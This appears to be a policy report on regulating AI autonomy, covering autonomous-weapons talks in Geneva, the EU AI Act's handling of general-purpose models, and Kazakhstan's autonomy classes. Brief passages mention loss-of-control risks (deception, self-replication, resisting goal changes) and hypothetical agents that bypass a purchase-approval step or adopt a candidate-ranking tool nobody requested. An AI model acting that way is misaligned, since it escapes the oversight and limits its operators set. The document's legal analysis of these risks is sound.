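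Russia's V2U drone is the clearest candidate for an autonomous weapon already in use. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Even if the drone can select its own targets, Russia may not let it do so. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a report from American public radio, still described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as under remote human control. Both accounts could be true if remote control is the norm and the V2U is an exception.

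Watts explains that the dispute is hard to resolve because outsiders generally can't tell whether an operator authorised a strike. When he and his colleague Ingvild Bode catalogued air-defence systems and loitering munitions (drones that circle an area before diving on a target) from public sources, they could describe only what autonomy might do in each system. A drone that waited for confirmation may leave the same wreckage as one that didn't. This is a serious problem for a law that applies only when no human made the decision, because outsiders would need the weapon's records to know whether the law applied.

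Under the American definition, the evidence refutes the claim that autonomous weapons do not yet exist. Phalanx and Harpy met that definition, or very nearly did, decades before the talks began. None of these weapons is evidence that a system meeting the British definition exists. It is still unclear how often, if at all, armies have let software choose people or vehicles as targets on an ordinary battlefield without anyone approving the attack.

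### The talks in Geneva and "meaningful human control"

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its parties, now 128, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They held informal expert meetings from 2014, then set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017.

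In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from that group. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the body of law that limits how wars are fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles also caution against attributing human qualities to the technology, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what a weapon "understands". They created no new legal duty and did not define the weapons.

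Much of the diplomatic argument has been about the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase avoided the dispute over autonomy by shifting attention from what a machine is to what a person can still do, but it has no agreed meaning either. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, its mission to the UN argued in 2016 that the right level varies with the circumstances. The two standards also differ in substance, since a commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon, while control suggests some hold over it afterwards.

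A person who formally controls a weapon may have little real control over it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and its crew had very little time to question the result. Watts and Bode found that in air defence more generally, as operators moved from controlling systems to supervising them, they sometimes lost track of the situation and of how the system was reaching its decisions.

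The phrase becomes more useful when negotiators turn it into limits on targets, area and time. The US directive already requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input. On this point, American policy is closer to what campaigners want than the diplomatic dispute suggests. The two sides disagree more about whether such limits should be binding international law.

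### A ban on some systems and rules for the rest

Most states that want a treaty favor a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, would ban unpredictable systems and those that target people directly, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It would limit the development and use of the rest. The ICRC's working definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the Pentagon's. It covers any weapon that can "select and attack targets without human intervention", as quoted in *Off the Leash*, a study of British military drones.

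Other governments have proposed a two-tier system that would ban far fewer weapons. In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states suggested outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict them. China's definition is narrower still. In a 2018 paper it described the weapons of concern as impossible to stop once started and able to expand their own abilities beyond human expectations. A government can support a ban on those terms without giving up anything it plans to build, so counting the states that say they want a ban is of little use without knowing what each would ban.

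Supporters of binding rules turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but cannot bind states. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A second, passed a year later by 166 to 3, called for consultations in New York. The United States voted for both, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against another in the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed the committee's resolution of October 2026, which called for negotiating an instrument.

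The states that oppose a treaty have two main arguments, and the better one is that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever the weapon. If a commander cannot foresee a weapon's effects well enough to meet those duties, using it is already unlawful. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat existing law or prohibit lawful weapons, possibly including some that reduce civilian deaths. The United States has argued that autonomy can help a weapon do what its commander intends. This argument is very strong for a system like Phalanx, because no sailor could approve each shot in time.

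It is weaker for a drone searching a town. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC doubts that machines can recognise when someone is. Existing law also leaves each government to judge its own weapons, often in secret, and does not specify how much the person who launches one must know, though a treaty could.

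The other argument is that a treaty is premature while states still disagree about what autonomous weapons are. A loose definition could outlaw a ship's defences. But the disagreement comes partly from the governments' own positions, and they have not said what would make a treaty timely. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the countries resisting a treaty, among them the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom, are investing heavily in these weapons. That investment is a reason to doubt that more evidence would change their position, though it doesn't refute their arguments.

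Those investments also make a later agreement harder to reach. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that the US defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026. Earlier in the year the White House had told the Pentagon to review its directive within 90 days, though no revised text appears to be public. A treaty in 2028 would have to limit programmes that already have budgets, factories and commanders, most of which were only plans and prototypes in 2014. An earlier agreement may not have been easy either, since the main military powers opposed binding rules then too.

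### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the same convention's early action on blinding lasers. In October 1995 its parties agreed a protocol that prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. A Chinese company had offered a portable blinding laser for sale, and the United States had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyesight, but no army had used them widely. The parties reached consensus, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the protocol.

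The precedent disproves the general claim that states can't ban a weapon until they have seen it in a major war. It also shows that a narrow ban can still allow related technology. Armies kept their laser range-finders and guidance systems, and the protocol does not cover blindness caused as a side effect of legitimate use. Similarly, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could still allow anti-missile guns.

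But blinding lasers were much easier to give up. They were a small class of devices with a single cruel effect that a doctor could confirm, and armies had other ways to disable a soldier. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and its military value grows as jamming improves. Autonomy is also partly software, so an update might enable a drone that recognises trucks to recognise people. The laser ban came before the weapons were widely used, but some autonomous weapons had been in service for decades when talks about them began.

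### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference, held about every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. It had a better basis for an agreement than earlier meetings because the expert group had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). WGCU reported that the United States instead proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

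The seven countries' proposal failed. In the early hours of 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 without committing to make it binding. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained that states would write the text first and then decide whether it should be binding, non-binding or a mixture. The experts now have to produce a text, which goes further than another round of discussion. But governments that oppose a treaty can help write the text and then refuse to be bound by it.

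Russia did the most to obstruct the meeting. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) cites diplomats who said Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. One diplomat from a country that favors new law called the result disappointing but said it "could have been much worse". LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. A government that uses drones heavily in war therefore does not necessarily oppose a treaty.

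Frustrated states could also negotiate outside the consensus process, as some did in the 1990s when they wrote the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States never ratified it, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly influence states that don't join. It might also lose members when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the Ottawa Convention because of the danger from Russia.

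## The EU AI Act: general-purpose AI left out, then brought in

While governments in Geneva were still discussing whether to write rules for autonomous weapons, the European Union (EU) wrote a general law on AI for civilian use, the AI Act. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, amend and adopt them. The national governments first planned to exempt general-purpose AI from the AI Act, but the final law gave it a chapter of its own. The Parliament had begun a few years earlier by asking whether an autonomous robot could itself owe compensation for the damage it caused.

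### Electronic persons

Liability usually falls on someone who could have foreseen and prevented the damage. Members of the European Parliament worried that a robot that learns from its own experience might do harm nobody could have foreseen, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. Their resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". They reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user.

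The resolution asked the Commission to study six options. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund. The last was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, "in the long run", the status of electronic persons responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. If a delivery robot knocked over a cyclist, she would presumably claim against the robot's own fund without having to prove what its programmer had done wrong.

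The resolution was not binding and was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Members wrote that, at least for now, a human had to be responsible. They also thought a trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's autonomy, which is nearly the opposite of holding the robot itself responsible.

In an open letter to the Commission, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics called the proposed legal status for robots "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote the letter, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), and criticised the Parliament for relying on science fiction. In the passage quoted by Gizmodo, the experts argued that legal personality on the human model would give robots rights such as pay or citizenship, in conflict with human rights. They argued that a company's kind of personality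 would not fit either, because a company has people who direct and represent it and a robot does not.

A law could require a robot's owner to represent it, so the point about companies is not decisive. Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert interviewed by Gizmodo, made the more practical objection that the status would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. A robot owns only what somebody has paid into its fund. If the fund holds €50,000 and the cyclist's care costs €400,000, either she goes without the rest of her care or someone else has to pay for it. A manufacturer whose losses stop at €50,000 also has less reason to fix the brakes. The resolution was open to this objection because another of its options would have limited the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund.

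By October 2020 the European Parliament had dropped the idea of legal personality for AI. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) called this unnecessary, because harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Members accepted that tracing a particular harm to a particular human decision might be impossible, so they proposed holding liable whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk, as the law does with car owners. They wanted strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for high-risk systems that act autonomously. They also wanted a list of these systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months. The vote was 626 to 25, according to the Parliament's summary.

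That would have been a separate regime triggered partly by autonomy, but it never became law. In 2022 the Commission proposed AI liability rules without strict liability, and it withdrew even those in 2025. A revised directive on defective products now covers software, whether or not it is autonomous.

### The 2021 proposal and the Slovenian exemption

The Commission modelled its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act on EU rules for products such as lifts and medical devices. Under the proposal, the company that puts a system on the market, called the provider, declares the system's "intended purpose". If that purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit, the provider has to meet requirements on data, documentation, oversight and accuracy before selling the system.

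This works well for a CV-ranking program but badly for a language model that customers can use for many different tasks, because the model has no single purpose to look up on the list. The proposal had no rule for such models.

In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, suggested a provision on general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) added an Article 52a and explained that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose. Selling or using one would therefore not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The draft's examples were modest: recognising images and speech, answering questions, and translating. General-purpose AI in this sense is much broader than the "strong AI" of the White House's 2020 draft.

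The EU Council's proposed changes to the AI Act excluded the developers of general-purpose systems, but anyone who gave such a system a high-risk purpose would become its provider and take on the duties. As Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows, the accompanying recital said that general-purpose systems should not "as such" trigger obligations. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* therefore overstated the exclusion when it concluded that the Council had excluded all general-purpose systems from the law.

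Suppose a recruitment firm with ten employees bought access to a large language model and turned it into a tool for ranking applicants. Under Article 52a, the firm would have had to vouch for the quality of training data it had never seen, while the model's developer would have had no obligations under the Act. In a progress report the same month, the Council of the EU defended the article on the ground that a general-purpose developer may have little influence over whether the final product complies, but the recruitment firm would have just as little influence over how the developer trained the model.

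### The reversal of 2022

France took over the Council presidency and replaced the exemption in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022) deleted Article 52a and applied most of the high-risk requirements to the developer of any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. These requirements covered risk management, data, technical documentation, information for users, accuracy and security. The text left out the article on human oversight, perhaps because a developer who doesn't know where a system will run would struggle to arrange for someone to oversee it there.

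The drafters kept the concept of intended purpose even though it did not fit. They added a clause under which any reference to intended purpose means possible use, which changes the term's meaning almost completely.

The French text also had two large gaps. A developer could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The text exempted small and medium-sized companies, although a company's size is a poor guide to how widely its software is used. Midjourney, whose image generator had millions of users in 2022, reportedly had about a dozen employees.

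On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the EU's member governments agreed on a common position that again postponed the question of how to regulate general-purpose AI. According to the Council's press release (Council of the EU, 2022), certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only once the Commission had specified how, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

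This was a better way to postpone rules than the American memorandum of 2020, because the governments named the subject, assigned the work to the Commission and described the evidence it should gather. But no one would have had new obligations until the Commission finished that work.

### The negotiations of 2023

The Parliament preferred to write the duties into the law itself. In June 2023 it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It proposed rules for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build many different products. The rules would apply to a model before anyone built it into a system, so they would no longer depend on predicting its uses.

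France, Germany and Italy objected in November. In a joint paper quoted by TechInformed, they insisted that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They wanted developers of foundation models to regulate themselves through mandatory codes of conduct and to publish "model cards" describing each model. Critics saw the influence of European developers, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

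The three governments have a serious argument that risk depends on how a model is used. The same model can write birthday poems or reject mortgage applications, and only the second use can stop someone from buying a house. But some dangers come from the model itself, wherever it runs. If a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, that ability is available through a general chatbot with no high-risk purpose, and no company that builds on the model is well placed to test for it.

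On 28 November Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise. This text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), combined the two approaches. It placed light duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning risk of serious harm on an EU-wide scale. The negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December after three days of talks, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) announced. The final text took effect in August 2024 and differs from the November compromise in some important ways.

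| | Compromise of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that creates a presumption | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough to require notification as a possible systemic-risk model | One of the criteria the Commission weighs |
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing |
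| Autonomy among the criteria for designating a model | Absent | Present |

The choice between a threshold of 10²⁶ and one of 10²⁵ operations determined whether the strictest rules would cover any model at first. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then the best-known model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have covered no existing model.

### How the presumption works

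All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

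A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to judge, Article 51 adds a presumption for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Engineers can estimate the total for a typical language model before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

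Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 such chips reach the threshold in about 29 days. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

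The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the threshold mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to act first.

Computing power is useful as a trigger because a company knows the amount in advance and an auditor can check it against electricity bills and chip records. But it does not measure capability or autonomy. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models whose abilities would once have caused alarm.

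### Autonomy, oversight and loss of control

Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model, including the model's size, data, computing power used, kinds of input and output, test results, and numbers of business and individual users. Autonomy appears in the item on test results, next to the model's ability to learn new tasks and "the tools it has access to".

Autonomy is an odd fit for the annex. Tests can show how long a model can work unaided, but not how much a company will let it do alone, and tools are a feature of the finished system more than of the model. The annex lets the Commission consider autonomy but gives it no way to measure autonomy in use, and nothing in the Act subjects a model to stricter rules because of autonomy alone.

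A different part of the law, Article 14, requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. A company using such a system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements do not cover an agent that orders stationery or manages a family's savings unsupervised, unless its task falls within a listed high-risk use.

The closest thing in EU law to a rule about AI that escapes control is in a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, harmful manipulation,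 cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It mentions deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in goals and the autonomous creation of other AI systems as possible causes. Signatories have to define levels of risk in advance, test their models against them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. They report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code includes a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight among the factors that can increase risk, which is closer to the real conditions of an agent than anything in Annex XIII.

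OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still meet the Act's duties by other means. The Code's bigger weakness is that signatories largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can question their choices and, since August 2026, impose fines.

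### What remains unsettled for agents

The Act does not mention AI agents. An agent is usually a general-purpose model plus software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so two sets of rules apply. The model's developer deals with systemic risk, while the rules for the finished system still depend on its intended purpose.

The seller of the office purchasing agent in the earlier example advertises it for orders and invoices, neither of which is a high-risk use. If the manager forwards it forty applications for a temporary job and asks it to choose the best three, the agent is being used for recruitment, which is on the high-risk list. Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, so the manager's employer may take on those duties through this one request. If the seller had advertised the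 agent for "any office task", the responsibility might lie with the seller instead. The Act has no rule for deciding when a declared purpose is so vague that it includes every listed use.

An agent can also put AI to a high-risk use that nobody requested. If told to fill a vacancy quickly, it might find an online tool that ranks candidates and use it. The law assumes that a person decides what the system is for before it starts, but an agent makes part of that decision while it works.

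Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how serious this is. Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a nonprofit, argue in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025) that the Act does govern agents, though its drafters did not have them in mind. They divide responsibility among the model's developer, the builder of the agent and the company using it. This is the most natural reading of the text, and it gives agents no general exemption. Luca Nannini and colleagues are less optimistic in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, and they advise providers to start with a complete inventory of what an agent can do and whom it affects. If they are right, the Act has in effect banned some agents by accident, without any debate about doing so.

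Incidents involving several agents are another gap. In January 2026, contributors to Tech Policy Press pointed out that the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on reporting serious incidents was written mostly as if a single system had caused the harm. When one company's buying agent and another's selling agent together drive a price to an absurd level, each provider can truthfully say that its system worked as designed.

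Other guidance has settled less than companies hoped. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, training that used more than 10²³ operations, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, is a sign that a model is general-purpose. That helps model developers, but not the office manager. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, the question on which doubts about agents are greatest.

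### Whether early frameworks shape later ones

The AI Act's drafting history is a good test of the argument that early policy choices shape later ones, because the documents show what each group of drafters inherited and what it changed. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models made that argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for expert advice after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, and legislators later drew on the report for SB 53, a state law on frontier models.

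The group warned that early choices in design and governance can limit later ones for a long time, and its main example was the internet. The engineers who built the early network assumed that users trusted one another and paid little attention to security. By the time criminals arrived, millions of machines depended on the original protocols, and adding security proved expensive and incomplete. The group concluded that there is limited time to set sensible rules.

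The example shows how technical standards become fixed, but it is weaker evidence about laws. Replacing an internet protocol requires millions of owners to change their equipment, while a parliament can replace a statute with one vote, so path dependence in law needs its own explanation. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that political institutions are especially hard to change because their designers often make them so and because people adapt their plans to them. Four mechanisms of path dependence seem plausible for AI law, though the evidence for them varies.

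The Act's best-documented borrowings are its definitions. Its definition of AI follows the OECD's, and its central concept came from product law. The Slovenian drafters introduced the term "general purpose AI system" to exempt such systems, and the French then reused the term, and much of the recital explaining it, to regulate them. The Slovenian text also made anyone who gives such a system a high-risk purpose its provider. A closely related rule survives in Article 25, where it now causes problems for people who use agents.

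Drafters may have kept "intended purpose" because it suits most software, so its persistence alone doesn't prove that an early choice trapped them. But the concept's merits don't easily explain the French clause that redefined it as "possible use". That clause looks more like the work of people who had a few weeks to fix a problem in a hundred pages built on the term.

The evidence from institutions is more mixed. In the November 2023 compromise, the Spanish chair explained that rules for general-purpose models would need a new, more centralised system of supervision, while national authorities would keep supervising AI systems. The negotiators could therefore create a new body when the existing plan didn't fit. But they also split supervision between models and systems, and every agent includes both. In 2026 the EU reduced this problem by giving the AI Office supervision of many systems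 that a company builds on its own model. National authorities generally still supervise an agent that a different company builds on the same model.

Companies that have already paid to comply with rules should be more likely to defend them, especially if the rules burden smaller rivals more. The 2021 progress report records governments' concerns that large companies could absorb the costs while smaller ones could not. The Commission had estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its price, excluding the cost of checking compliance. There is little sign so far that such spending has led companies to defend the rules. Most had not finished preparing for the high-risk rules when they began asking for a delay.

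The EU openly hoped that other countries would copy its rules. In 2017 the Parliament did not want Europe "to adopt and live with standards set by others", and in 2021 ministers thought the Act could give the EU the global lead. Like the Act, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places duties on AI in listed sensitive fields and further duties on models above a computing threshold. But the Korean government set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Neither Britain nor the US Congress has passed anything similar.

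Electronic personhood suggests that being early is not enough for a proposal to shape later law. The idea was famous, but almost none of it made it into the AI Act. It had no binding text for others to copy, no agency to defend it and no companies that had paid to comply with it.

### What legislators could still change

The best reply to the argument from early shaping is that legislators can amend laws, and the EU has done so. Before the Act was final, its treatment of general-purpose AI went from an exemption to a full chapter in about two years. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because changing a draft disrupts nobody. Path dependence is supposed to begin once people rely on a law, which is also when, according to the Collingridge dilemma, change becomes hard.

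In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. Duties for the listed uses, including human oversight, were postponed to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The amendment took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

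Legislators also agreed on a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, according to an April note by the Council of the EU (2026). The issue had become urgent that winter, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real people. So the EU can tighten a law as well as relax it, and it can act quickly when everyone recognises the harm.

The rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added last, have applied since August 2025, while the rules for tools with a fixed purpose, which the Commission wrote first, do not yet apply. The amendment did not change the Act's structure. High-risk status still depends on intended purpose, models and systems still have separate rules, and agents still have no category of their own.

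The Commission's powers to revise the Act have the same limits. It can change the 10²⁵ threshold and the Annex XIII criteria without a new law. It must review the high-risk list every year, rather than every six months as the Parliament wanted in 2020, and it can add uses only in fields already on the list, such as employment or education. Under Article 7, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it when adding a use. If the EU wanted stricter rules for every agent that spends money or signs contracts without a person's approval, whatever the field, the Commission would have to propose another amending law.

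## Kazakhstan and Russia: high autonomy reserved for later law, and human-set goals written into a definition

Kazakhstan's parliament tried to give autonomy more legal weight than it has in the EU's AI Act. It started with a proposal to ban fully autonomous AI and ended with a law that sorts AI systems by how independently they decide and leaves the most independent ones to later laws. Russia has reportedly dealt with the subject in a definition that describes large AI models as ones whose goals a person sets.

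### The ban in the first draft

Kazakhstan's AI bill reached the Mazhilis, the lower house of parliament, on 5 February 2025. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* reported the main provisions, based on a text published by Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who presented the bill.

The draft law divided AI systems into assistants, semi-autonomous systems and fully autonomous systems. An assistant helps a user who makes every final decision. A semi-autonomous system may make some decisions within preset parameters, and whoever gave it that right can intervene or change the results. A fully autonomous system makes decisions regardless of preset parameters and outside its owner's control. The draft prohibited creating fully autonomous systems in Kazakhstan or putting them into circulation there.

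The ban would have covered very little, because it applied only to systems that both operated outside their preset parameters and were beyond their owner's control. The office purchasing agent with a monthly budget of €300 keeps to a preset limit, so it would not have been fully autonomous even if nobody could cancel its orders. Few companies would want to sell software that met both conditions. The 2022 European proposal to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control had the same weakness.

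The draft prohibited creating and releasing fully autonomous systems, but not operating them. It therefore might not have applied when an owner lost control of a system by accident, a case where such a ban might still matter. A developer who had built an ordinary agent and later lost control of it could have argued that they never created a fully autonomous system.

The three groups also left a gap. A program that stays within its parameters but that nobody can interrupt or correct once it starts fits neither the semi-autonomous group, which requires that people can intervene, nor the fully autonomous group, which requires that the system not be confined to its parameters.

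### From "fully autonomous" to "highly autonomous"

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed the law on 17 November 2025. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) reports that it took effect on 18 January 2026 and was the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prohibits seven kinds of AI system, such as those that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but fully autonomous AI is not among them. Some press reports wrongly said that the law bans it, perhaps because they relied on coverage of the draft.

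Article 17 keeps three levels but defines them differently. At low autonomy, the system prepares recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice. At medium autonomy, the system makes decisions, but a person can still correct or cancel them. At high autonomy, correction or cancellation by a person is "completely excluded or technically impossible".

Preset parameters no longer matter under this definition. A system can stay within every limit its owner set and still have high autonomy if nobody can correct its decisions. The new definition therefore covers far more systems than the old one. It also closes the draft's gap, since any system that makes its own decisions has medium autonomy if a person can correct them and high autonomy if nobody can.

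Article 17's test is also only whether someone can correct or cancel the system's decisions. The draft's test was whether the owner could control the system as a whole, which might include watching it, changing its settings or switching it off. The Article 17 test is more precise, and an outsider could often apply it by looking at what happens after a decision. But it doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the power to intervene, so an agent that nobody has checked for three months has medium autonomy as long as somebody could have reversed its decisions.

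The signed text is weaker than the draft in one respect, because it describes systems "designed for" autonomous decisions, while the draft described how systems behave. Suppose a developer builds an agent that must ask for approval before each purchase, and the agent bypasses that step. On a literal reading, the agent still has low autonomy because the developer designed it that way. A regulator could argue that the agent's actual behaviour should count for more than its design, but the law does not settle the point.

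The law imposes no duties specific to low or medium autonomy. The classification's only legal consequence is a provision that Kazakhstan's laws will set the "specifics" of creating and operating highly autonomous systems. Owners and other holders of AI systems are responsible for classifying them by risk, but the law makes nobody responsible for classifying them by autonomy.

The definitions in Article 1 set another limit. An AI system runs on one or more AI models, and a model is software "developed to perform specialized tasks" that can adapt and learn from experience. The 2020 US memorandum used almost the same phrase to describe its focus on narrow AI. Taken literally, the definition might leave out a general-purpose language model, which is not built for specialised tasks. Parliament probably did not intend this, because the same law regulates synthetic text and video and covers copyright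 in users' prompts. The ministry responsible for AI can also approve criteria for deciding what counts as an AI system.

Explaining the definitions to senators, Smyshlyayeva described AI as an entirely new kind of entity that could exist even in biological media, according to the Senate's transcript of 23 October 2025. For that reason, she said, the drafters kept "artificial intelligence" itself out of legal relations and began regulating only at the level of the AI system, which is a piece of information technology with an owner.

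### Three systems under Article 17

The difference between the two texts is easiest to see in particular systems.

| System | Draft of early 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation feed | Assistant, or semi-autonomous if ranking counts as a decision | Low autonomy, or medium if ranking counts as a decision |
| Trading program with irreversible trades | Semi-autonomous | High autonomy |
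| Agent that a person can stop midway | Semi-autonomous | Medium autonomy if its acts can be undone, otherwise unclear |

Article 17 doesn't specify which of a system's acts counts as "the decision", so the autonomy level of a video site's recommendation feed is unclear. If the decision is what to watch, the feed seems to fit the definition of low autonomy almost word for word, since it produces recommendations and the viewer chooses. If the decision is which twenty videos out of several million to show, the feed has medium autonomy, because nobody approves the ranking but the company can change it and the viewer can hide a video.

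Under the draft, the trading program was semi-autonomous because it traded within limits its owner had set, and the owner could intervene by changing them or switching it off. Under the signed law, it has high autonomy because nobody can cancel a completed trade. The broker can make the opposite trade, but that compensates for the first trade at the market's price rather than cancelling it, though the broker might argue that it counts as a correction. If the program sells 1,000 shares at 500 tenge each and the price rises to 540 before the broker buys them back, undoing the sale costs 40,000 tenge, plus fees.

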